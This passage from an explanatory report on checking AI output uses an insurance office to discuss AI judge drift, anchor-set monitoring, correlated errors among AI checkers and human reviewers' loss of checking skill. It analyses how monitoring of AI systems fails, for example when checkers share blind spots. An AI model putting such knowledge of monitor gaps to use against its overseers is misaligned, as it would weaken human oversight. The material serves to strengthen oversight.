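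New kinds of cases can make an unchanged judge less accurate. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) had judges rate a shopping chatbot's replies and abruptly changed the mix of replies partway through. Before the change, one method of revising a GPT-5.4-nano judge's instructions had made its error 58 percent lower than with the original instructions. Immediately after the change, its error was 12 percent higher than with the original instructions. Further recalibration made it 25 percent lower. The revised instructions may have fitted the earlier cases too closely, though the experiment does not establish this.

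To tell the three changes apart, the office needs three comparisons, each of which holds different things fixed.

| What the office does | What stays fixed | What a change in the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rescores old summaries that people have labelled | Claims, policies, summaries and human labels | The judge changed |
| Runs the 400 test cases through the working model again | Claims and policies | The working model changed, if the judge is steady |
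| Has people and the judge mark a sample of new summaries | The labelling instructions | The judge handles the new cases less well, if its results on the old summaries are steady |

### The anchor-set method

The old summaries in the first row form an anchor set, a collection of fixed cases with frozen human labels. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, gives a procedure for using one:

1. Before monitoring starts, people label a set of finished outputs. Li used 200. Nobody changes the outputs or labels afterwards.
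2. The judge scores the whole set, and the user records the average gap between its scores and the human ones. This baseline does not have to be zero, since a judge can be consistently a little generous.
3. During normal work, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor after every five new items.
4. A statistical test compares each new gap with the baseline and accumulates evidence that the judge has become more lenient or harsher.
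5. If the evidence passes a threshold, the user concludes that the judge has changed.
6. If scores on current work fall, the user waits for a set number of items before blaming the working model. If the anchors raise an alarm before the wait ends, the user attributes the fall to the judge.

The office stored the anchor summaries last year, so a worse working model or a new kind of claim cannot change them. Any lasting change in their scores must therefore come from the judge, including its instructions and the software that delivers them.

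The wait is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the scores of current work, which may set off the alarm for that work first. Li made a judge harsher by instructing it to reserve the top mark for flawless work. The method wrongly blamed the working system in 29 of 120 runs with a wait of 50 items, and in 10 with a wait of 300. The user also needs enough anchors. In a test with an artificial fall in scores, the method had only 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, and it blamed the wrong component in 48 of 60 runs.

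Rescoring costs little. At Li's price of about $0.0016 per call, the office's 400 rescorings a month would cost around 60 cents, though rescoring full insurance policies would cost more because they are longer than Li's texts. Most of the expense is the human labelling at the start.

### Continuous testing without constant false alarms

Frequent testing produces false alarms here too. Li applied a common test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate after every rescoring, and it raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the runs in which the judge stayed the same.

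Li's own test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with £1 and bets at each rescoring that the judge has become more lenient. The gambler chooses each stake using only earlier results and can never go into debt. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, so on average the gambler neither gains nor loses. The chance of *ever* turning £1 into £100 is then at most 1 in 100, however long the gambler plays. The office can therefore check the total after every bet without raising the risk of a false alarm. If the total reaches £100, the likely explanation is that the judge has changed.

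In Li's version, the gap between the judge and the human label ranges from 0 to 1. Each rescoring multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + stake × (gap − baseline). With a baseline of 0.50 and a stake of 1, a gap of 0.60 multiplies the money by 1.10 and a gap of 0.45 multiplies it by 0.95. If a more lenient judge made the money grow by 5 percent with each rescoring, the total would pass £100 after 95. Li ran ten of these bets at once, one in each direction for five scoring criteria, so the total risk of a false alarm was at most 10 percent.

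The test raised false alarms in 2 of the 60 runs that had no change. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, average scores rose by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test detected this change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 items. The insurance office handles that many in a week. With 50 anchors and a rescoring every 20 items, the test detected the same change in only 4 runs.

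The test tracks averages, so it could miss a judge that has become more lenient on flood claims and harsher by the same amount on theft claims, or one that has stopped distinguishing good work from bad. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examines an AI judge of research proposals after its model changed from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2. The new version gave a single score to 93 percent of the proposals, and 59 percent of the proposals selected as the top 30 percent changed. The office should therefore also compare the judge's verdicts on individual anchors.

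Anchors go out of date like any other test cases, so Li recommends relabelling them periodically and calculating a new baseline.

### Newer and larger judges

A newer or larger model is not reliably a better judge. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7, on four sets of human judgements. The table compares the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges.

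| Test | Task | Cases | Correct, 1.7 billion | Correct, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Pick the better of two deliberately tricky answers | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Pick the answer that people preferred | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM | Pick the better answer in a broad mix of tasks | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict | Grade one technical answer on three levels | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% |

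The researchers compared each model with the next one in its series on the three tests with paired answers. Only 2 of the 18 comparisons showed a significant gain after correction for the number of tests, and both were between models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points. The results show that a new version number is poor evidence of a better judge, but the releases may still have differed in quality, because tests of this size can miss small gains.

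Some model updates make an AI judge worse. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in hosted models that mark essays. Agreement with human markers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose by about 0.03 to 0.06 from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 0.09 to 0.13 from 4.5 to 4.6. Some updates also made the judges stricter and others made them more lenient, even within one model family.

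Before adopting a new judge, the office should therefore test it on the office's own labelled cases, using the same case-by-case comparison as for a new working model.

### Checking the judge on new work

Kong and colleagues describe how Netflix checks its judges on current output. During the tests, people relabelled about 300 explanations a week. The sample included explanations that passed at once, passed after revision or never passed, and it favoured newly added titles. At least three people labelled each explanation, and the majority label became the reference.

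The team then scored the judge and each rater against these majority labels. The judge's score could be at most two standard deviations below the raters' average. For example, if three raters catch 92, 90 and 88 percent of the bad explanations, their average is 90 percent and the standard deviation is 2 points, so the judge must catch at least 86 percent. If the raters instead catch 98, 90 and 82 percent, the standard deviation is 8 points and the judge needs to catch only 74 percent.

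This rule avoids penalising the judge in a week when the cases are hard for people too. But poorly trained raters would also disagree more, which would lower the standard for the judge. With only three raters, the standard deviation is also a rough estimate. An office that used this rule would therefore need a fixed minimum standard as well.

Netflix's judges stayed within the limit in every weekly sample of the five-week test, so the team never had to retune them, and the retuning procedure remains untested in live use. The human reviewers still found faults that the scores missed, such as comparisons between stand-up comedy specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts. They revised the criteria when such a pattern recurred.

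The insurance office could not match the scale of this exercise, since 300 summaries a week is well over half its output. It could have people label 50 a month, mostly summaries that the judge flagged or that cover new kinds of policy, plus some that the judge passed, to find errors it missed.

### Correlated errors

A second checker can catch mistakes that the first one misses, but it helps less when the two checkers' errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to miss the same mistakes.

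Suppose two checkers each miss 20 percent of faulty summaries. If their misses are independent, the second misses 20 percent of what the first missed, so 4 percent get past both (0.20 × 0.20). If their misses are correlated and the second misses 60 percent of what the first missed, 12 percent get past both (0.20 × 0.60). With 60 faulty summaries a month, on average 12 get past one checker, 2.4 get past two independent checkers, and 7.2 get past the two correlated checkers.

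Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the relationship as a formula. If the checkers' miss rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example, 0.12 = 0.04 + ρ × 0.16, so ρ is 0.5.

The second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 5 percent of the 1,940 sound summaries, and these mistakes are independent, needless flags rise from 97 to about 189. Suppose a missed exclusion does 12 times as much harm as a needless flag. If the checkers' misses are independent, the second checker catches 9.6 more errors a month, which prevents as much harm as 115 needless flags would do and so justifies the extra 92. If their misses are correlated, it catches only 4.8 more, equivalent to 58 flags, and adding it does more harm than good.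 The false alarms may overlap as well, which would mean fewer extra flags, so the office has to measure both misses and false alarms before it decides whether to add the second checker.

A team can run two AI checkers on the same labelled cases and count the errors that both miss. The cases should contain real errors made by the model that does the work, because a checker that readily finds planted errors may still miss the kind that model makes.

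### How much models' errors overlap

Asking the same model again improves accuracy very little. Yang and colleagues took a majority vote of repeated answers from the smallest Qwen3 judge on LLMBar. Accuracy was 46.3 percent with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) explains mathematically why repeated checks stop helping. The errors that survive the first check are mostly ones that this kind of checker tends to miss, so the second check has a harder set to catch. In Han's example, half the answers are initially wrong and each check misses 30 percent of the wrong ones on average, with a correlation of 0.3.

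| Number of checks passed | Wrong answers among those that pass, if checks were independent | Wrong answers among those that pass, with correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Repeating a check will not remove errors that the checker never catches. A judge that always misses one tenth of the office's omissions will let through 6 of the 60 every month.

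Using different models helps more, but their errors overlap too. Kim and colleagues compared over 350 models and found that, on one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

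Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which by a standard formula makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. On a second dataset, the majority vote was right 77.7 percent of the time and the best single judge 84.2 percent. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings. The models' errors may overlap less on tasks with clearer answers.

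Models can make the same errors even on problems with clear answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed the same 17 (5.2 percent). A calculation based on correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2 percent. Voting could not have corrected these failures, because no model gave the correct answer. The count is small, however, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

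Choosing a judge from a different company than the model it checks is often recommended, but in one test this did little to stop both models from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

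The formula shows why a checker's accuracy can matter more than its model family. If both of the office's checkers miss 20 percent of errors, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the number of errors both miss from 5.9 to 4.9 a month. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both miss rates to 15 percent reduces it to 4.1.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had similar difficulty separating the two effects. Song placed 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. However, this pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another company, did no better than Opus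 4.6 reviewing its own work.

Some errors that two models share can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite in separate requests. If both models accept that a policy covers flood damage and also accept that it excludes flood damage, they share at least one error. The method catches only contradictions, so it misses cases where both models consistently give the same wrong answer, and their agreement can be mistaken for confirmation.

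### One hundred planted errors

In Litvak's planted-error experiment, the worst system caught 30 of the 100 errors and the best caught 71, but all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

The misses of the eleven systems in Litvak's ranking were strongly correlated. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. In fact, all eleven missed the seven remaining errors, or 7 in 100. These were all omissions, so a twelfth system that also lacked the original text would probably miss them too.

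Pooling also creates more comments to read. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates. The experiment did not measure false alarms, so it cannot show whether finding the extra 22 errors was worth the additional reading.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured false positives by running 12 reviewing systems on clean papers and on papers with 357 planted errors. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10 percent. AI judges decided most of the verdicts, so these rates also depend on the judges.

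The same study suggests that giving a second check different evidence or tools is a better way to make it differ from the first. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, retrieves the cited papers and compares them with the claims. On astrophysics papers, it caught 46.7 percent of the planted citation errors, while no other system caught more than 26.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79.1 percent of numerical errors with detailed instructions alone, and 91.1 percent when it could also run code. Skepthical's advantage on citation errors disappeared on machine-learning papers, possibly because that literature was already in the other models' training data.

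The insurance office would therefore probably gain more from a program that checks the count of exclusions against the policy records than from a third judge that reads the same summary in the same way.

### A frozen judge or an updated one

The office can freeze a judge by storing an open-weight model with its instructions and serving software, and running it on the office's own computers. Apart from random variation, the frozen judge gives the same summary the same score in December as in January, so a fall in its average score must come from the summaries or the claims behind them.

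Freezing a judge keeps its scores comparable over time but doesn't prevent them from becoming less accurate. In the experiment by Kleinkop and colleagues, a Gemma 4 judge on a local server also lost accuracy when the mix of cases changed. As working models improve, a frozen judge falls further behind and may reject correct summaries that it cannot follow. The judges in the study by Kim and colleagues similarly rejected correct answers they had not found themselves. Statistical correction can only partly make up for this. Kohli cites a proof that a judge no more capable than the model it marks can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

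A hosted judge can improve without any work by the office, and the best ones are more capable than the open-weight models the office could freeze. But the provider can change or retire a hosted judge, and scores from before and after a change are not comparable.

The office can use a frozen judge to follow trends over several years and a current hosted judge to find errors in this month's summaries. When it replaces either one, it should run the old and new judges on the same anchors and recent summaries while both are available.

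Suppose the old judge flags 24 of 400 recent summaries (6 percent) and the new one flags 36 of the same 400 (9 percent). If the monthly rate then rises from 6 to 9 percent, the change of judge accounts for the rise, and the working model may not have become worse. The totals do not show which judge is right. If the new judge added 20 flags and dropped 8, people need to read those 28 summaries to find out whether it is catching more errors or only raising more false alarms.

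## How human checking skill forms and how it is lost

Every check in the insurance office depends on people at some point. They label the test cases and anchors, and they decide which of two disagreeing judges is right. If they can no longer recognise a missing exclusion, their mistakes will spread into the tests and judges that rely on their labels.

The worry that automation erodes the skills of the people who supervise it predates language models, and goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. As Gan and Gan summarise the argument, automation takes away the ordinary work that keeps operators skilled, but still leaves them to handle abnormal situations. Operators who are needed only in emergencies will therefore be out of practice when one happens.

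### Four reasons for a missed error

Suppose a reviewer approves an insurance summary that leaves out a flood exclusion. The reviewer may never have learned to spot such omissions, or may have lost the skill through lack of practice. A skilled reviewer may still miss the omission because they knew too little about the particular claim, or because they trusted an AI judge that had approved the summary, which psychologists call automation bias.

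| Cause | Example | Test result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill never acquired | A reviewer joined after the office began using AI and has never prepared a summary alone | Low score without AI, both now and at the start |
| Skill lost through disuse | For two years, an experienced reviewer has read only the summaries that the judge flagged | Low score without AI now, but a higher one before |
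| Automation bias | A reviewer has doubts about a summary but passes it because the judge did | Good score without AI, but many misses when the judge's wrong verdict is visible |
| Case not followed | A reviewer takes over a claim after AI has handled months of correspondence | Many misses on a quick reading, but few after time with the whole file |

The remedies differ too. The new reviewer needs training and the experienced one needs practice. A reviewer who defers to the judge might do better if the office hid its verdict until the reviewer had decided. Someone new to a claim needs the file and time to read it.

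The office should test its reviewers before it introduces a new AI tool, because without an earlier score it can't tell a skill that has faded from one that never formed. Each test needs many cases. Even with 100 faulty and 100 sound summaries in each test, one reviewer's d′ has to fall by about 0.7 before the change is statistically significant. For example, a reviewer who used to catch 80 percent of omissions would have to drop to about 56 percent, with false alarms steady at 5 percent. Combining the results of several reviewers can reveal a smaller decline.

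To detect automation bias, the office can collect summaries with omissions that the judge missed, then give them to reviewers with the judge's verdict hidden or visible at random. If reviewers catch 70 percent of the omissions when the verdict is hidden but only 45 percent when they can see that the judge passed the summary, seeing the verdict is causing the extra misses.

Gan and Gan also show how to estimate how much a reviewer *should* gain from a judge. If the two make independent errors and the reviewer makes full use of the judge's scores, the squares of their d′ values add up. The invented reviewer has a d′ of 2.49, and a judge that catches 70 percent of omissions with 5 percent false alarms has a d′ of 2.17. Their squares, 6.2 and 4.7, add up to 10.9, which gives a joint d′ of 3.3, enough to catch 95 percent of omissions at the same false-alarm rate. If the reviewer and judge together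 catch only 85 percent, the reviewer may be deferring to the judge. But their errors may also be correlated, or the judge may return only "pass" or "fail", which contains less information than a score. The test with hidden verdicts can help separate these explanations.

### Learning a skill with AI help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, were given an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

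The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is about 15 percent of the total, although the paper and Anthropic's summary both report a gap of 17 percent. The difference between the groups' averages was 0.74 standard deviations (Cohen's d, a different measure from a checker's d′). The programmers with AI were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

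The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether people can find and explain errors in code and are the part of the experiment closest to checking. Shen and Tamkin think the gap was widest there because the programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result.

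People with access to the assistant used it in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched their screen recordings and sorted the participants into six groups.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
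| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who left the debugging to the assistant scored lowest and were also the slowest. However, the groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners from the start. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, which do more of the work without user input.

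The experiment also shows how hard it is to keep people from using AI during a test. In the first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25 percent did. The researchers moved to another platform, where they could record participants' screens. An office that tests its reviewers' unaided skill needs a similar safeguard.

### When the help stops

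After using AI, people can also do worse without it on tasks they already know. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments, two with fractions and one with reading comprehension. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, loaded with the correct answers, while the control group worked without AI throughout. After 5 to 12 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone.

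| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved by control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by control group | Cohen's d for solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. In the second trial, the researchers screened participants before the AI appeared, and the effect was less than half as large. The difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

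Adults do not forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the gap must have other causes. Part of it may reflect more recent practice, because the control group had just worked through about a dozen problems by hand. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers also make unaided work feel more laborious, so people give up sooner. In the second trial, 61 percent of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. But people had again chosen how to use the AI, so the difference may reflect who chose each approach rather than the approach itself.

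Persistence matters in a check with no obvious end, such as deciding whether a summary has left out anything relevant, because a reviewer who gives up earlier will probably miss more. But the trials tested people immediately and used problems with a single right answer, so they don't show whether the effect lasts or extends to reviewing.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn more when they lose more points for using help. In the study, 124 people worked on logic puzzles that required arranging six objects to satisfy five rules. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then under one of three conditions for 20 minutes, then alone again. One group had no help. The other two could reveal the correct position of one object, for a deduction of 0.1 point in one group and 0.18 in the other. A solved puzzle earned one point.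 The "AI" was a simulation that was always right.

The lower-price group asked for help an average of 6.7 times, compared with 3.3 times in the higher-price group. From the first phase to the last, the lower-price group's speed at placing objects correctly rose by 1.3 objects a minute, compared with 2.0 in the group without help. Neither difference is significant at the 5 percent level. The clearest difference was in final speed. The lower-price group took 112 seconds per puzzle, or about 32 puzzles an hour, while the group without help took 92 seconds, or about 39 an hour. The lower-price group was no less accurate. A similar slowdown among reviewers would reduce how much work they could check, even if they missed no more errors.

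The share of time a person spent working before asking for help predicted how much they improved, although the estimate was only just distinguishable from zero. The number of requests did not predict improvement. Wu and colleagues did not assign people to think longer, so the result does not establish that thinking longer caused the improvement.

### Judging new claims

Judging whether a claim is true is closer to a reviewer's work than solving fractions is. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, argues that studies of this skill should separate the immediate effect of losing a tool from the lasting effect of having used it. The size of the lasting effect also depends on whom the AI users are compared with. In Trattner's invented example, people working unaided correctly judge 70 percent of new claims after practising with AI, 70 percent after practising alone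 and 60 percent after no practice. The AI users do 10 points better than people who didn't practise and have learned as much as those who practised alone, even if their accuracy drops by 20 points when the tool is removed.

Trattner discusses a month-long study by Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, in which people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fabricated. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and then judged new items alone. Of the 105 people who started, 67 finished all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

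The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points during the discussions, but unaided accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the fall came from people accepting more fabricated items as real. They remained about as good at recognising real items. If they had only become more reluctant to call something fake, they would have recognised more of the real items, so their ability to tell real from fabricated items (sensitivity, in signal-detection terms) had declined.

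The study is weak evidence that the chatbot caused the decline. Everyone used it, so its effect can't be separated from that of growing boredom with the task. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI help, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that people partly recovered between sessions.

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) included groups without AI. The researchers recruited 961 adults in the United States and tested them after a session of about 14 minutes. About ten days later, they tested them again without help on new claims.

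| Activity in the first session | Accuracy immediately afterwards | Accuracy on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Read an AI system's verdict and evidence | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Explored the evidence with the AI system | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Checked a claim by searching alone | 73.2% | 77.1% |

The two groups with AI judged new claims about as well as people who had read unrelated news. Their large gains did not extend to these claims, but there is no sign that a single session damaged the skill they already had.

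The result for people who searched alone is less reliable. The researchers added this group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and only 46 percent of its members returned, compared with 67 to 75 percent in the other groups. Those who returned may have been the better or more determined searchers. Churina and colleagues also cite earlier research in which searching online increased belief in false claims.

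Making people think before they see the AI's answer may not be enough to teach them to judge claims without it. Trattner describes a trial in which some participants saw the AI's verdict first, while others saw evidence and had to commit to a judgement before seeing the verdict. About eight days later, 474 of the 552 participants judged 16 new claims without AI. Those who had committed first did no better, with odds of a correct answer 0.79 times those of the others (95 percent interval from 0.62 to just over 1).

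### Losing a skill through disuse

Researchers can show that a skill has faded only by studying people who once had it, and much of the evidence comes from aviation. Gan and Gan cite research in which unused skills decayed faster for mental tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than for physical ones. Similarly, airline pilots who rely on automation keep their ability to handle the controls better than the mental skills that manual flight requires, such as diagnosing a failure. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. By analogy, a reviewer's years in the job are weak evidence that they can still find omissions.

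The best-known evidence on AI and skill loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their centres began using AI in others. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, collect the objections to the study. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, and the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Suppose doctors always detect adenomas in 71 percent of the patients who have them. The detection rate is then 28.4 percent if 40 percent of patients have adenomas, but 22.4 percent if only 31.5 percent do, even though the doctors'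 skill is the same.

The study also did not report how long doctors inspected the bowel while withdrawing the camera. A shorter inspection would suggest less effort rather than less skill. A loss of skill should also have lowered the number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths, but neither fell significantly. With only 19 doctors, the study could have missed a modest fall, so this result weakens the case for lost skill without refuting it.

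An earlier randomised trial found that the same kind of AI did not improve detection. That makes it harder to argue that doctors did worse because they had come to rely on the AI, though people can also rely on a tool that does not help them. Margondai and colleagues still counted this one contested study as the main field evidence that AI erodes skill, alongside the pattern from aviation and some small or correlational studies.

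*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study from the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany, surveyed students and staff three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. On the hardest of four problems, 47.8 percent answered correctly, but the share who believed they were right was 34.6 percentage points higher. The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether AI use caused this overconfidence.

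### Deferring to the tool or losing track of the case

A skilled reviewer can miss an error because a tool missed it. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people with an imperfect automated aid overlook problems it fails to flag and follow its wrong advice. Experts do this too, and neither training nor instructions had prevented it. Trattner describes a more recent study in which fallible fact-checking advice from a language model made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones while they could see it.

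The experiments on learning provide little evidence about this problem because their assistants were almost always right. Wu and colleagues programmed theirs to be perfect, and Liu and colleagues gave theirs the answers. Rani and colleagues removed the 6 of their 55 news items that the chatbot had misjudged. Participants who started with a wrong answer were right to change it, and did so in 81 percent of the conversations. The insurance reviewer's job, by contrast, is to catch the AI's errors. Someone who has learned from hundreds of correct verdicts to trust the AI judge will find it harder to question the wrong ones.

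Reviewers can also fail because they lack context. Suppose AI has handled a claim for three months, and in one message the customer mentioned that the house had stood empty since spring. A reviewer who takes over at the end may know the empty-home exclusion well but have no reason to think of it if they haven't seen that message. More training in policy wording would not help, and a test with only short, self-contained cases would not reveal the problem. The office should therefore include some claims with a long history in the test and limit the time for reading them.

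### Checking compared with producing

Most of these experiments measured how well people solve problems, not how well they find errors in someone else's work. The main exceptions are the debugging questions, the studies of news and claims, and the colonoscopy study. The difference matters least for unbounded checks, because someone who has never worked out which exclusions apply to a water leak will struggle to notice that a summary has left one out. People can lose much more skill and still do a bounded check, such as comparing a quotation with the policy.

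Checking skill could fade even in someone who checks AI work all day. A clerk who used to write 100 summaries a month may now review 2,000, which could give them more practice at checking. But people learn from practice only if they find out when they were wrong, and a reviewer who misses an exclusion may never hear of it unless the claim ends in a dispute. A better model also gives the reviewer fewer errors to learn from. If its omission rate falls from 3 to 1 percent, 2,000 summaries contain 20 omissions instead of 60. If an AI judge then flags most of those, the reviewer rarely has to find one alone.

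The experiments are also short compared with a career. Participants used AI in sessions lasting from minutes to about an hour, and even the month-long study had only three sessions. Trattner cites one much longer study, which followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months and estimated that adopting AI raised homework marks but lowered closed-book exam marks. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI and were still learning their subjects, so the result is a poor guide to how quickly an experienced reviewer's skill declines.

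### Reasons to expect less harm

The effect of AI help on skill depends on its form. Trattner reports that in a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025), high-school students given unrestricted AI help with mathematics practice did better during practice but worse afterwards than students without AI. A version of the AI designed to guide students through the work largely avoided this loss. In another study, people made better decisions with AI help and showed no measurable loss of skill when it ended. In a task that involved recommending exercises, explanations that contrasted two options improved people's later unaided choices more than explanations of a single option.

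Rani and colleagues found a similar pattern in the conversations they studied. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to be slightly worse at spotting fabricated news during the discussion but better afterwards. This was one of many correlations in an exploratory analysis, and there was no such benefit in the trial where people had to commit to a judgement first. Guided help is a promising way to preserve learning, but an office should test whether it works for its own reviewers.

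Calculators also give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which they improved students' mathematical skills. But calculators leave the reasoning to the student, while a language model can do that too. People can also build skill outside routine work. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. An office could therefore keep its reviewers skilled without having them write every summary by hand.

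New tools also require new skills, which can be worth more than the old ones. The insurance reviewer now has to judge a list of exclusions that the model set aside, decide whether an AI judge's reason is sound, and write criteria that another person can apply. A test designed for the old way of working would miss these new skills and record only the loss of old ones.

Some checking knowledge is not worth preserving when the model changes. A reviewer of AI-written insurance summaries who has learned that the old model often leaves out flood exclusions will look for those first. If the new model reports flood exclusions reliably but tends to omit the empty-home exclusion, the habit wastes time and may draw attention away from the new fault. Knowing what the policies cover and how claims arise remains useful whichever model writes the summaries.

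## How much human checking skill to keep

Reviewers keep their checking skill only if they practise, which takes time from other work. If an AI judge catches nearly every omission, the insurance office may see little point in having people look for omissions without it. But the provider can withdraw the judge, or the judge can start to miss exclusions in a new kind of policy. The office then depends on its reserve, the checking skill its reviewers still have. Gan and Gan have built a mathematical model of how large that reserve should be and why an organisation might let it shrink.

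### How the model works

The organisation in the model looks for one specified kind of error and wrongly flags a fixed 5 percent of sound work. The model measures evidence in units of d′ squared, because independent evidence from people and from an automated checker then adds up:

d′² of the whole check = baseline + trained skill + automated checker

The baseline is how well people can detect errors without training in the particular task. In the paper's example it is 0.25, enough to catch about 13 percent of errors.

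Trained skill fades unless people maintain it. In each period a fixed share disappears, while practice and training add to the rest:

next period's skill = surviving share × this period's skill + what practice and training add

Practice means doing some routine work by hand, which is slower than leaving it to the AI, and training costs money. In the model, the organisation chooses how much practice and training to pay for in each period, aiming to minimise the long-run sum of skill costs and harm from missed errors. It foresees the loss of skill, so if it keeps only a small reserve, it does so deliberately. It also bears all the harm from missed errors. An organisation that bears only part of that harm keeps even less skill.

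### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Suppose more training would raise the reviewers' skill from 2 to 3. The value of that training depends on how good the checker is.

| Automated checker | Errors caught with a skill of 2 | Errors caught with a skill of 3 | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 56% | About 12 points |
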